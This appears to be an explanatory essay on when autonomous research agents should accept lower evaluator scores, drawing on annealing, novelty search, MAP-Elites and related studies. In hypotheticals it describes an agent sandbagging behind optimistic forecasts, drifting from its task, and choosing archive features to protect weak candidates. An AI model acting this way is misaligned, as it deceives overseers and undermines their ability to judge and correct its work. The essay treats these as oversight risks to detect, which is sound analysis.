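# Accepting temporary score regressions as a safety problem for autonomous research agents

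## What does it mean for a research agent to accept a lower score?

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that runs experiments by itself. It changes a program, a model or a method, measures the result, and decides what to try next. In the systems discussed here, a large language model writes the changes and an evaluator (a test or program) scores each version. A person sets the task, starts the run, and may not look at it again for hours or days, while the agent decides hundreds of times which version to work from. The best-scoring version is the obvious choice, but there is sometimes a case for continuing from one that scores worse, and the overseer (the person or separate system that judges the agent's work) has to decide whether to allow it.

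AI agents already do a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labor. That figure counts running time on many kinds of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much of the effort produced anything useful. People at OpenAI still judge which results to pursue, but they can hardly read every step when agents run for about three times as many hours as people work.

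### The loop

The simplest public example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), released in March 2026. The agent edits only the training file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. A second file holds the human's written instructions, and a third holds the data and the evaluator, which the agent must not change. After each edit, the agent trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts a separate set of text. The agent keeps the edit if the result improves and discards it otherwise. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred a night, and the human can read a log of them in the morning. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that Karpathy left an agent running this way for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

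Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted the loop to economic forecasting and wrote it out as an algorithm. In slightly simplified form, the procedure that Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gives is this:

1. Score the starting version and call it τ_best.
2. The agent reads the log of earlier attempts and proposes a new version, τ_k.
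3. The evaluator scores τ_k.
4. If the score of τ_k beats the score of τ_best, τ_k becomes the new τ_best. Otherwise the agent goes back to τ_best.
5. Add the attempt and its score to the log, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Each version is a *candidate*. The best-scoring candidate so far, τ_best, is the *incumbent*. Step 4 is the *acceptance rule*, which decides whether the search goes on from the new candidate or returns to an earlier one. A *lineage* is the chain of candidates that leads from a starting version to a later one, each made by changing the one before. (Karpathy and Shin both score by error, so for them a smaller number is better. "Lower" here always means worse.)

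Under this keep-or-revert rule, scores along the lineage only rise, and the agent always works from the incumbent, the best version so far. Any looser rule lets the agent work from another version while the best one is kept in storage.

A looser rule is meant to help a search escape a *local optimum*, a candidate that no small change improves although better candidates exist elsewhere. A strict keep-or-revert search that reaches one by small changes will stay there, because every way out begins with a lower score. Research agents seem to get stuck in a similar way. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming-contest problem. The runs' best scores levelled off between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps stayed wide after much more computation. The researchers then had a language model judge which submitted programs took similar approaches,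 and mapped the programs from its answers. Each run's programs mostly sat close together on the map, in what the paper calls an "idea basin".

The map does not prove that no small change would have helped. It is also not clear that a strict acceptance rule kept the agents stuck, since the experiment let them edit and submit as they chose. An agent can therefore get stuck in one family of ideas even when nothing forces it back to its best version, and how often accepting a temporarily lower score would help it escape remains an open question. Some older search methods accept lower scores on purpose. Simulated annealing, for example, accepts worse candidates at random and does so less often as the search goes on.

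### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to make a data-processing program faster. The evaluator runs the program on a fixed set of inputs, checks that the answers are right, and gives faster programs higher scores. After a day of small improvements, the current version scores 70, and further tweaks don't raise the score.

The agent then restructures the code. The old program handled records one at a time, while the new one groups them into blocks that several processor cores could work on at once. The agent has not yet written the code that distributes the blocks, so a single core still does all the work and must also build the blocks. The new version scores 62. In its log, the agent writes that the new structure will allow a score of 78.

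Keep-or-revert would discard the new version at once. Should the overseer let the agent continue from it?

### Four things "accepting" can mean

"Accepting a lower score" can refer to at least four acts: testing a weak candidate, storing it, building on it, and putting it into use. These acts carry very different risks, and an overseer can permit one without permitting the next.

Testing is usually harmless, and every search requires it. Across Shin's three runs, the agents tried 661 candidates, of which 504 failed to improve on the best score and another 8 crashed. In one run, the fourth attempt had a forecast error of 1.96 when the best so far was 1.47. The agent logged the failure and moved on, having lost only the time the test took. Any danger comes from running unfamiliar code, whether or not it scores well. In the running example, the restructured program has already been tested, and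 the 62 is only the result of that test.

Storing the candidate adds a little risk and has some benefits for oversight. Shin saved every candidate, including the rejects, so that a person with access to the original working directory could recompute its score later instead of trusting the log. But the agent could also draw on the rejects for new proposals, because Shin's instructions told it to try "combining previous near-misses" if it ran out of ideas. Some search methods go further and keep an archive of earlier candidates, any of which the search may return to.

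When the agent builds on the weaker candidate, it has made an *accepted regression*, which increases risk in several ways. All later work inherits the restructured code and any fault in it. Each edit makes the decision harder to undo, because going back to the version that scored 70 means abandoning all the work done since. The meaning of "improvement" also changes. If the next edit raises the score from 62 to 65, the new candidate is 3 points better than its parent but still 5 points worse than the incumbent. A log that records only the change from parent to child could show ten improvements in a row while the program remained slower than it was at the start.

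Putting the candidate into use is the most serious step because it has consequences outside the experiment. If the company installs the version that scored 62, its customers wait longer for their results, and reverting the code later does not recover the time they lost. The company can usually avoid this risk by keeping the old version in service while the agent works on the new structure. Development and use cannot be kept separate in this way when the agent is improving its own code, because it has to run a version of itself to build with it.

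A good score is also not enough to clear a candidate for use. In Shin's third run, the agent followed keep-or-revert throughout and accepted 46 improvements. The final forecasting method's error on the search data was 0.81 times that of a simple average of the available forecasts. On later data, which Shin assembled only after the search had ended, the ratio was 1.09, meaning the method did worse than the simple average.

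### Justified is not the same as successful

An accepted regression can be *justified* without being *successful*, and vice versa. It is justified if, on the evidence available when the agent or overseer accepted it, its expected benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It is successful if it later leads to a candidate better than the old incumbent.

Suppose the agent times each part of the program before restructuring it and finds that four fifths of the running time goes to work that several cores could share. It proposes a limit of twenty experiments and keeps the old version intact. On the fifteenth experiment, it discovers that a software library the program depends on can serve only one core at a time. The score never gets past 66, so the agent goes back to the old version, which scores 70. The bet was reasonable even though it failed. Because the agent had kept the old version, the company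 lost fifteen experiments and some of the overseer's attention rather than 8 points of speed.

Now suppose the agent measured nothing and restructured the code on a hunch. The blocks turn out to be useless, but during the rewrite the agent happens to delete a slow and unnecessary step, and the score reaches 78. Accepting the regression worked, but it was still careless. An overseer who looks only at results will approve of it and mark down the better-prepared attempt. Over many runs, judging this way favors agents that gamble.

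The phrase "evidence available" leaves unclear who has the evidence. The agent has read the whole program and may know things about it that the overseer does not. If the overseer cannot check those things, they are of limited help in deciding what to permit, even if they are true. A timing measurement is much more useful here than a bare forecast of 78 because somebody else can repeat it.

### Four explanations for the same number

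At the moment the score drops, the overseer sees a 62 and a promise. At least four stories fit.

| Explanation | What has happened in the example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | The new structure is slower only until the agent writes the code that shares out the blocks. | Let the work continue, within a limit. |
| Evaluator fault | The new version is really no slower. Another job was occupying the test machine during the timing. | Fix the evaluator and score both versions again. |
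| Drift | The agent has slid from making the program faster to making its code more elegant, and has no plan to return. | Go back to the version that scored 70 and restate the task. |
| Sandbagging | The agent could write a faster version now and is deliberately holding back. | Stop the run and investigate the agent. |

Diagnosing the cause of a lower score matters because different causes call for conflicting responses. Waiting is right if the drop is an investment, but it would also serve the aims of a sandbagging agent. Reverting is right for drift, but if the evaluator was at fault, it discards good work and leaves the fault in place to distort the next measurement.

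The agent's own account is not enough to establish why its score fell. An agent that has drifted might still forecast a score of 78, and a sandbagging agent would have a motive to do so. More than one explanation can also apply. An agent can drift halfway through a real investment, or a faulty evaluator can make a modest temporary loss look large. An honest investment may also be a bad idea, and the agent should then stop even though nobody has misbehaved.

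### What the simple rule protects

The main advantage of rejecting every change that lowers the score is that the overseer doesn't need to know why the score fell. If it drops from 70 to 62, the agent returns to the version that scored 70, whether the drop came from a bold plan or from sabotage. The check only compares two numbers, so it can run all night without a human, and nobody has to read code or trust the agent's explanations. As long as the evaluator stays fixed and gives repeatable scores, the working version can never score below the one the overseer started with.

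Even when the rule is in force, it protects only what the evaluator measures. Shin had instructed the agent to tune one particular forecasting method and not to combine it with others. As gains became harder to find, the runs moved away from that instruction, and the rule allowed this because the scores were improving. The log did show the change of direction afterwards. The rule also can't make an agent try. A sandbagging agent can keep proposing poor candidates, all of which the rule will reject, and the only visible symptom will be a run that makes no progress. The damage in that case is limited to wasted time, because later work won't build on the rejected candidates.

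Once the overseer permits a regression, that containment is gone. In the example, the score stops being a usable test from the fall to 62 until some later version beats 70. A climb to 66 could mean that the investment is starting to produce gains, but it could equally come from a drifting agent that made an incidental improvement, or from a sandbagging agent that released a little of what it was holding back. A further fall to 58 would not show that the plan has failed either, since a large reconstruction may get slower again before it gets faster.

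The stretch of lower scores also has no natural end. At 64, the agent might report that the blocks need a different memory layout, which will lower the score by another few points now but allow 80 later. That could be true, but if the overseer has set no limit on how long the score can stay down or how far it can fall, the agent can answer every disappointing score with a new forecast, and no result from the evaluator would count against continuing.

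## When does accepting a lower score help a search?

Simulated annealing can accept a worse candidate without a forecast of where it will lead. The decision depends on the size of the drop, a setting called the temperature, and chance. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, applied the method to laying out computer circuits and to finding short round trips through a list of cities. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into an orderly structure and sudden cooling freezes its defects in place.

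### The annealing rule

The search makes a small random change to its current candidate and scores the result. If the new score is at least as good as the old one, the search accepts the change. If the new score is worse, the search accepts it with probability

exp((new score − old score) / T)

where T is the temperature, measured in the same points as the score. Suppose the score falls by 2 points. At T = 2 the probability is exp(−1), or about 0.37, so the search accepts roughly one such drop in three. At T = 0.5 it is exp(−4), or about 0.02, which is one drop in fifty.

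Annealing is much less likely to accept bigger drops. In the running example the score fell by 8 points, from 70 to 62. Annealing would accept that drop with probability 0.02 at T = 2, and about once in nine million tries at T = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the agent's forecast of 78. Splitting the drop into smaller ones doesn't make it more likely to be accepted, since the probability of accepting four successive 2-point drops at T = 2 is 0.37⁴, also about 0.02.

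The temperature starts high and falls over the run. Kirkpatrick (1984), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing: Quantitative Studies*, describes doubling the temperature until the search accepts at least 80% of a few hundred trial changes, then lowering it by a constant ratio, with a fixed amount of searching at each level. Early in the run, the search accepts most changes, including many that lower the score. By the end, it accepts almost only improvements, as a keep-or-revert search does. The search can store the best candidate found so far to avoid losing it, as Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) recommend in their review, *Simulated Annealing*.

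### What the guarantee requires

Mathematicians have proved that annealing ends up at a best possible candidate, but only under demanding conditions. Some chain of small changes must lead from any candidate to any other, and the cooling must be slow enough. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, studied temperatures of the form

T = c / log(1 + t)

where t counts the steps taken so far. The search converges on the best candidates if and only if c is at least as large as the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not itself a best candidate. The depth of a local optimum is the smallest fall in score that the search must put up with on its way to something better. "Converges" means that the probability of being at a best candidate approaches 1 as the number of steps grows without limit.

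"Without limit" matters in practice. Suppose the deepest trap in the running example is 8 points deep, so c must be at least 8. With c = 8, the temperature falls to 2 after about 54 experiments, 1 after about 3,000, and 0.5 after about 8.9 million. At twelve experiments an hour, the pace of Karpathy's loop, reaching 0.5 would take more than 80 years. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis add that this kind of analysis cannot show that annealing is better than trying every candidate in turn, because the constants in the bounds are often larger than the number of candidates.

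The practical case for annealing therefore rests on experiments. The natural alternative is restarting, which means running a keep-or-revert search many times and taking the best result. Kirkpatrick compared the two by splitting 512-node networks in half while cutting as few links as possible. One annealing run took about as long as 12 keep-or-revert runs. The best of 12 such runs would typically be about two standard deviations better than their average, whereas annealing was five to ten standard deviations better, depending on how densely the nodes were linked. On networks of 2,048 nodes, annealing was 10 to 18 standard deviations better than the keep-or-revert average and took 14 to 24 times as long as a single keep-or-revert run.

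Annealing's lead was much smaller on round trips through 400 randomly placed cities. It found tours about 2% shorter than those from an improvement-only search that used more elaborate rearrangements, and it took somewhat less time. Kirkpatrick conceded that with differences this small, the simplest methods might be good enough in practice. In later tests that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review, annealing consistently did worse than an algorithm designed specifically for such tours.

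### Deceptive objectives

Annealing still takes its direction from the score, because it accepts every rise and only some of the falls. If the score slopes the wrong way over a wide region, the search will usually follow a random step down with a step back up. A score whose improvements lead the search away from the best solutions is a *deceptive objective*. (Nobody is lying in this sense of "deceptive". The score is simply a bad guide to the problem.)

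Lehman and Stanley (2011) give a clear example in *Abandoning Objectives*, using a simulated robot in a maze. Each candidate is a small neural network that steers the robot, using sensors that detect walls and the direction of the exit. The evaluator lets the robot drive for a fixed time, then measures its straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls. A shorter distance gives a higher score.

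In the hard version of the maze, dead ends lead toward the exit and stop short of it. A network that steers the robot into one scores well, and small changes to the network tend to leave the robot against the same wall. The correct route first leads away from the exit, so a network that has learned only the beginning of it scores worse than one stuck in the dead end. A search that selects only for score will keep the stuck network and discard the promising one.

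### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the score while choosing what to build on. It works as follows:

1. Describe each candidate's behavior. In the maze, the description is just the place where the robot ended up.
2. Compare that place with the end points of the other robots in the current population and of those in an archive. Find the k nearest and average the distances to them. In symbols, novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbors of x.
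3. If the novelty is above a set threshold, add the candidate to the archive permanently, so that later robots earn little for ending in the same place.
4. Make the next candidates by changing and combining the most novel ones. Stop when a robot reaches the exit.

Suppose k is 3. One robot stops in the crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 2. Another stops in an empty corner far from the exit, at distances of 20, 30 and 40, so its novelty is 30. The search builds on the second robot although its score is much worse. Once robots have ended in all the easily reached places, a new robot can be novel only by getting around walls that stopped the others.

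Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. In the medium maze, novelty search and the score-following search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while the score-following search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs and the score-following search in 3. A third version, which chose networks at random, succeeded in 4, so following the score worked no better there than choosing at random.

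The losing method already tolerated lower scores more than keep-or-revert does. It maintained a population of 250 networks and shielded unusual network structures from competition, which gave some weaker candidates time to develop, but that was not enough in this maze. The experiment doesn't show how annealing would have done, since Lehman and Stanley did not test it, and novelty search goes well beyond accepting an occasional regression.

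The results also depended on how behavior was described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the exit, so the search treated them as the same.

### Harder mazes

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) extended the test to two harder mazes and added a new method, surprise search. It groups the robots' end points, predicts each group's next position by extending its movement over the last two generations in a straight line, and favors robots that end far from these predictions. Unlike novelty search, it can favor a return to places that earlier robots reached if the recent trend was leading elsewhere.

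*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the original mazes and added a harder one, using a different kind of neural network and a simpler way of evolving it. The table gives the number of successful runs in the difficult mazes for all three studies.

| Maze | Runs per method | Following the score | Novelty search | Surprise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
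| Hard (Lehman and Stanley) | 40 | 3 | 39 | not tested |
| Very hard (Gravina and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 85 | 99 |
| Extremely hard (Gravina and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 48 | 67 |
| Hard, rebuilt (Herel and colleagues) | 50 | 0 | 23 | not tested |
| Super-hard (Herel and colleagues) | 50 | 0 | 14 | not tested |

Following the score did worse than novelty search every time, but the size of novelty search's advantage varied. Novelty search solved nearly every run of the original hard maze but fewer than half in the rebuilt one, so some of the original success must have come from the particular network and breeding method. Herel and colleagues also tried scattering small rewards around the maze at random and giving each to the first robot that reached it. This simpler scheme, which doesn't measure novelty, solved 35 runs in the rebuilt hard maze and 24 in the super-hard one.

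### The stepping-stone argument

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman draw a much broader lesson from this work. They think objectives offer less assurance for ambitious aims than for modest ones, such as a better golf swing. An ambitious goal is many changes away, and the candidates along the way, called *stepping stones*, may have little value in themselves and may look nothing like the goal. A score that measures closeness to the goal will rank them low, and a search that follows the score will discard them. Nobody can fix this by writing a better score, because that would require knowing the stepping stones in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that the more ambitious the objective, the less informative its gradient. Stanley and Lehman therefore argue that the search should collect what is new or interesting and see where it leads.

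Lehman and Stanley's simplest illustration is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries the obvious escape of pulling their fingers apart. To get free, the person has to push their fingers together, which looks like a step back.

One piece of evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked from a small set and software produced variations on them. Other visitors could continue from any published picture. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a picture of a skull that users reached in 74 generations without setting out to make one. Researchers then made that picture the target and had the same evolutionary algorithm select for resemblance to it. None of the twenty attempts, each 30,000 generations long, reproduced it.

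Novelty search works well only when it runs out of easy new behaviors to find, which may not happen in a very large space. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive into empty ground and always find a new place to stop. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the score-following search in 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Novelty search did about as well in the enclosed maze when the behavior description was much longer. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, which lengthened the description from 2 numbers to 400. Novelty search had trouble outside the maze because a robot could behave differently without learning anything about walls. Computer programs are probably more like the open ground than the maze, because an agent can write endless versions that differ in ways that don't matter.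 A research agent that searched for novelty would also need some check on quality, as in MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate found of each kind.

Woolley and Stanley themselves call the original mazes "deceptive by design", so a large win on them is weak evidence of how often ordinary problems mislead a search. Gravina and colleagues ran a better test, trying each method 50 times on each of 60 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search succeeded in more runs than the score-following search in 40% of the mazes and fewer in 15%, and the two tied in the rest. Surprise search did better than the score-following search in 56% and worse in 5%. Both methods still have an advantage in these mazes, but it is far smaller than the 39 successes against 3 in the original mazes. The comparison is probably still a little biased toward the new methods, because the researchers set the range of difficulty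 to avoid mazes that every method would solve quickly or that none could solve.

Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search on a task other researchers had used, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for the search that rewarded distance. Many of the robots from the distance search ended up lunging forward for fewer than four steps. However, Lehman and Stanley left out the usual aids, such as enforcing a symmetrical gait, to keep the task as hard and general as possible, so a well-informed engineer would have started with an easier problem.

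The skull became a target only after Picbreeder's users had found it. The failed attempts show that selecting for resemblance was a bad way to reach that exact picture, but not that free exploration would have reached it if someone had asked for a skull at the start. A second Picbreeder might well have produced other memorable pictures and no skull. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* also cites natural evolution and the history of technology, mathematics and art, which had no single fixed goal. Hindsight is a problem for these examples too, because people remember the odd detours that led to an invention and nobody keeps a list of the ones that led nowhere.

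The maze experiments avoid this problem because the researchers fixed the exit in advance and counted every failure. But the experiments took place in small, enclosed worlds. Ambitious research takes place in very large spaces, where the evidence consists mostly of successes that people picked out afterwards. The stepping-stone argument gives good reason to doubt that the score is always the best guide, without giving nearly as much reason to expect any particular low-scoring candidate to lead to a better result.

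This limits how far an agent can rely on the argument. If it calls the version that scored 62 a stepping stone, it is only restating its forecast, since any bad candidate might turn out to be one. Woolley and Stanley think people are good at spotting the promising candidates. In their maze experiments, a search in which a person occasionally chose among the candidates was three to four times faster than novelty search alone. But it is presumably harder to see promise in a half-finished program than in a robot moving through a maze, where a person can watch its progress.

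### When a lower score is worth accepting

Accepting a lower score can help only if the problem has several separate optima. If small improvements lead to the best candidate from any starting point, accepting a lower score only wastes experiments. One sign of separate optima is that independent runs level off at different scores, as the eight runs by Cai and colleagues did. Similar final scores are weaker evidence that there is only one optimum. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, 37 of 40 score-following runs failed, and someone who saw only their similar scores might have concluded that there was nothing better to find.

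The search also needs a passable route from one optimum to another. A deep valley is hard to cross, but Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis note that the number of routes matters as well as the depth. Annealing may be very unlikely to escape along any one path but still have a good chance of escaping if there are many. Crossing can be harder in software than this suggests, because a half-converted program may crash and get no score.

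Sometimes the agent can avoid the temporary drop in score by making one larger change. When a search is stuck, human experts use complex moves that Kirkpatrick compares to "tunnelling" through a barrier. In the running example, the agent could write the code that distributes the blocks before submitting anything, and the evaluator would never record a 62. An overseer can reasonably ask why the agent needs a score for the unfinished version. The agent may have a good reason, such as the change being too big to get right without testing it in parts. Researchers have since tried annealing with language-model agents, but these agents can make large, purposeful changes, so results from annealing with small random changes may not apply to them.

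Finally, the search needs to run long enough for scores to recover and pass the incumbent's. Novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average when it solved the hard maze. That is practical with a simulated robot, but at twelve experiments an hour it would take four months. A search that stops partway through the regression will have found nothing better than the incumbent.

The same experiments could instead go to restarts or ordinary improvements. Suppose the agent in the running example wants twenty experiments for a one-in-four chance of reaching 78, and will otherwise return to the stored version that scored 70. The expected gain is a quarter of 8 points, or 2 points. The regression is worth accepting if the expected gain from using those twenty experiments in other ways is less than 2 points. This may well be true after a day of tweaks that no longer raise the score. On the first morning,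 when a few small edits might add 5 points, the agent should make those edits first.

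## Can a search keep weaker candidates without giving up its best one?

Under keep-or-revert, the agent must choose between the version that scored 70 and the restructured version that scored 62. A search with an archive can store both and work from each at different times. It needs a rule for what to store, because keeping everything would leave the agent with hundreds of failed attempts to choose from. *Quality-diversity* methods keep the best candidate they find of each kind. In the standard versions, a person decides in advance what counts as a kind.

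### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the simplest such method. The user chooses a few features that describe how candidates differ and divides each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a *cell*. If the candidates are robot designs and the features are height and weight, one cell will hold the fastest robot found so far that is both tall and light. The search then runs like this:

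1. Generate some random candidates, score them, measure their features and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal chances for all, and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
3. Score the copy and measure its features to find its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant scores lower, put the copy there. Otherwise discard the copy.
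5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the overseer of the data-processing program chooses two features, the number of records the program handles at once and the memory it uses. After the first day, the grid looks like this:

| Memory used | One record at a time | Blocks of records | Whole file at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 GB | 70 | empty | empty |
| 1 GB or more | 66 | empty | 55 |

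The search picks the 70, restructures it and gets the version that scores 62. This version handles records in blocks and needs little memory. Its cell is empty, so the search keeps it, and the 70 stays where it was. The 62 would also have replaced a 55 in that cell, but the search would have discarded it if the cell had held a 64.

So far the search has only stored the weaker version. It accepts the regression when step 2 picks the 62 as a starting point, which now happens in one experiment out of four. If one of those experiments adds the code that distributes the blocks and scores 78, the 78 takes over the cell and becomes the incumbent, without the search using the agent's forecast.

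Treating candidates equally takes many experiments. If the block design needs twenty, the search must run about eighty in total to give it that many. With a thousand full cells, the search would have to run about 20,000.

MAP-Elites still keeps only the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. Suppose the block version needs a new memory layout that lowers its score from 62 to 59 before it can reach 80. If the version scoring 59 belongs in the same cell, the search discards it, just as keep-or-revert would. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) tested a variant with a second place in each cell, where a weaker candidate had a 30% chance of being saved whatever its score. In two difficult mazes, with cells based on where the robot stopped, this variant got significantly further than the standard version.

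### Coverage and the quality-diversity score

Researchers usually judge an archive by two numbers as well as its best score. *Coverage* is the share of cells that the search has filled. The *quality-diversity score*, or QD-score, adds up the scores of all the stored candidates:

QD(A) = sum of f(A[c]) over all filled cells c

where A[c] is the candidate in cell c and f is its score. In the example, the first grid has a coverage of 3/6 and a QD-score of 70 + 66 + 55 = 191. Storing the 62 raises coverage to 4/6 and the QD-score to 253, although the best program is no faster than before. As *GAE* (2026) points out, the QD-score can never fall, because a cell changes hands only when the new candidate is strictly better. (This assumes that no score is negative.)

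A search can have high coverage and still keep many poor candidates. In an easier maze, Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites 20 times on a grid of 1,024 cells, where the maximum possible QD-score was 1,024,000. Most runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three had also filled every cell, but many of their robots were driving around inside the main dead end in different ways.

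### What the weaker candidates were good for

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to build a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot. The search sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. It tried 40 million gaits in simulation over about two weeks and filled about 13,000 cells, or roughly 83%.

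On the real, undamaged robot, the gaits chosen from the archive had a median speed of 0.32 meters per second, against 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait. The researchers then shortened, disconnected or removed legs. The hand-designed gait slowed to about 0.04 meters per second. The robot tried gaits from the archive, using each result to update its estimates for similar gaits, and typically found a good one after 8 trials and about a minute. With the gaits it found, its median speed was between 0.17 and 0.24 meters per second, depending on the damage. When a middle leg was missing, the gaits that still worked well came from the cells for gaits that used that leg least.

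An archive with only the fastest gait would have helped much less. But the weaker gaits became valuable because the robot changed, whereas a research agent usually faces the same evaluator throughout. Its overseer mainly wants to know whether keeping weaker candidates improves the best one the agent finds.

Mouret and Clune's evidence on this question is mixed. They evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns, using a grid of 512 by 512 cells and 20 runs per method. MAP-Elites found better top networks than an evolutionary search that selected only for score. On simulated soft robots, it filled far more of its grid, but its best robots were not significantly faster. Mouret and Clune called all of these data preliminary.

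They also traced the ancestors of four networks picked at random from a final archive. The lineages passed through many distant parts of the grid. This fits the idea that one kind of candidate can be a stepping stone to another, but it is weaker evidence for accepting lower scores, because a lineage can cross many cells while its score keeps rising.

### Returning before exploring

A stored candidate is useful only if the search can get back to it. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued that game-playing algorithms often failed to do this. Some lost the ability to reach promising places they had already visited. Others could still reach them, but random exploratory moves on the way threw them off course.

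The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of situations in a game. It picks one, favoring those that look promising, and restores the game to exactly that point before making random moves. It groups similar-looking screens into cells, stores any situation that falls in a new cell, and replaces an old entry when it finds a better route to the same cell. A second phase trains a player to follow the best routes reliably.

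Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618. It averaged 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored no points under the same test conditions.

A robotics test helps show why Go-Explore worked. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with an algorithm that used the same cells and earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones, but could not jump back to a saved situation. That algorithm never found the reward, even with 50 times as much training as Go-Explore's exploration phase. The search therefore needed a reliable way to return to saved situations as well as good cells.

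Research agents have an advantage here because git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can restore an old program in seconds. But git cannot undo anything the agent did outside the program's files, such as deleting a database.

### What an overseer gains

MAP-Elites replaces a candidate only when a higher-scoring one of the same kind arrives, so the best score in the archive never falls. But the candidate with the best measured score may not be the best candidate. If a lucky timing run gives a slow program a score of 75, that program stays in the archive until another of the same kind scores above 75.

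The larger benefit is that the overseer can check the reason for keeping each weaker candidate. The search keeps the candidate that scored 62 because it is the fastest version so far that handles records in blocks and uses less than 1 GB. The overseer can confirm this by running the program and looking at the other stored scores, without relying on the forecast of 78. This reason only justifies storing the candidate, and is little help in deciding whether to spend another twenty experiments on the block design.

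An archive can also make faults in the evaluator easier to see. In Mouret and Clune's soft-robot grid, one narrow column scored unusually well because its robots, shaped like thin vertical sheets, benefited from a quirk in the simulator. A search that returned only one winner might have hidden this pattern for hundreds of runs. But MAP-Elites still stored the sheets as the best of their kind and could generate new candidates from them.

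To inspect a lineage, the overseer needs a record of each candidate's parent and a copy of every ancestor. Standard MAP-Elites discards a candidate when a better one takes its cell, so the search must save these records and copies separately.

### Choosing the features

Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and a bad choice can be worse than having no features at all. Pugh and colleagues compared two descriptions of a robot's behavior in their difficult mazes: where the robot stopped, and which direction it mostly faced during each fifth of the run. A robot can produce every combination of directions without getting near the exit. Over 20 runs per method, every search based only on directions made significantly less progress than a search that simply followed the score. Every search that used stopping places, alone or with directions, made more progress than the score-following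 search.

Useful features are harder to find for programs. *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses a language model to write document-retrieval programs, sorts them by code length and by how many edits separate them from the others. Both are easy to measure, but a program can get longer without working any differently. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in its language-model experiments, where hand-designed features led mostly to differences in presentation and few in strategy. An archive built on such features fills up with candidates that differ in ways that don't matter, and the search uses most of its budget on them.

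One response is to automate the choice of features. *AutoQD* (2025) derives them from the candidates' behavior, and *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) has a language model propose them. This saves work, but letting the agent under oversight choose the features is dangerous. If it can add a feature called "ready for parallel processing" after seeing the candidate that scored 62, it can make that candidate the best of its kind. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 cells, so in a run of a hundred experiments almost every candidate could have a cell to itself. The agent's stated reason for keeping a weaker candidate is worth checking only if someone else fixed the features before the run and the agent cannot edit the code that measures them.

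Well-chosen features don't make a candidate safe. Suppose a version of the program gains speed by switching off a security check that the evaluator doesn't test. Keep-or-revert would discard it if it scored below the current best, but MAP-Elites may store it and build on it for weeks. The risk is greater when the stored programs are themselves agents, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Candidates therefore have to pass a safety test before they are stored. If the overseer finds a problem later, they can at least use the lineage to find other candidates that may have inherited it.

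### SwarmResearch

*SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps weaker candidates without a grid. A language-model agent called the Shepherd starts other agents and chooses which stored version each one works from. Each agent has its own git branch, a separate line of versions, so its changes don't affect the other branches.

*Explorers* begin with an empty conversation and try one new idea. They save the result even if it scores worse than the version they started from. *Optimizers* inherit the previous agent's conversation, continue its work, and make five small changes under a keep-or-revert rule. The Shepherd decides whether anyone builds on a weaker branch, and its instructions state that continuing from versions that didn't improve can be productive. An overseer can read the Shepherd's reasons but can't recompute them the way they could recompute a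 memory measurement.

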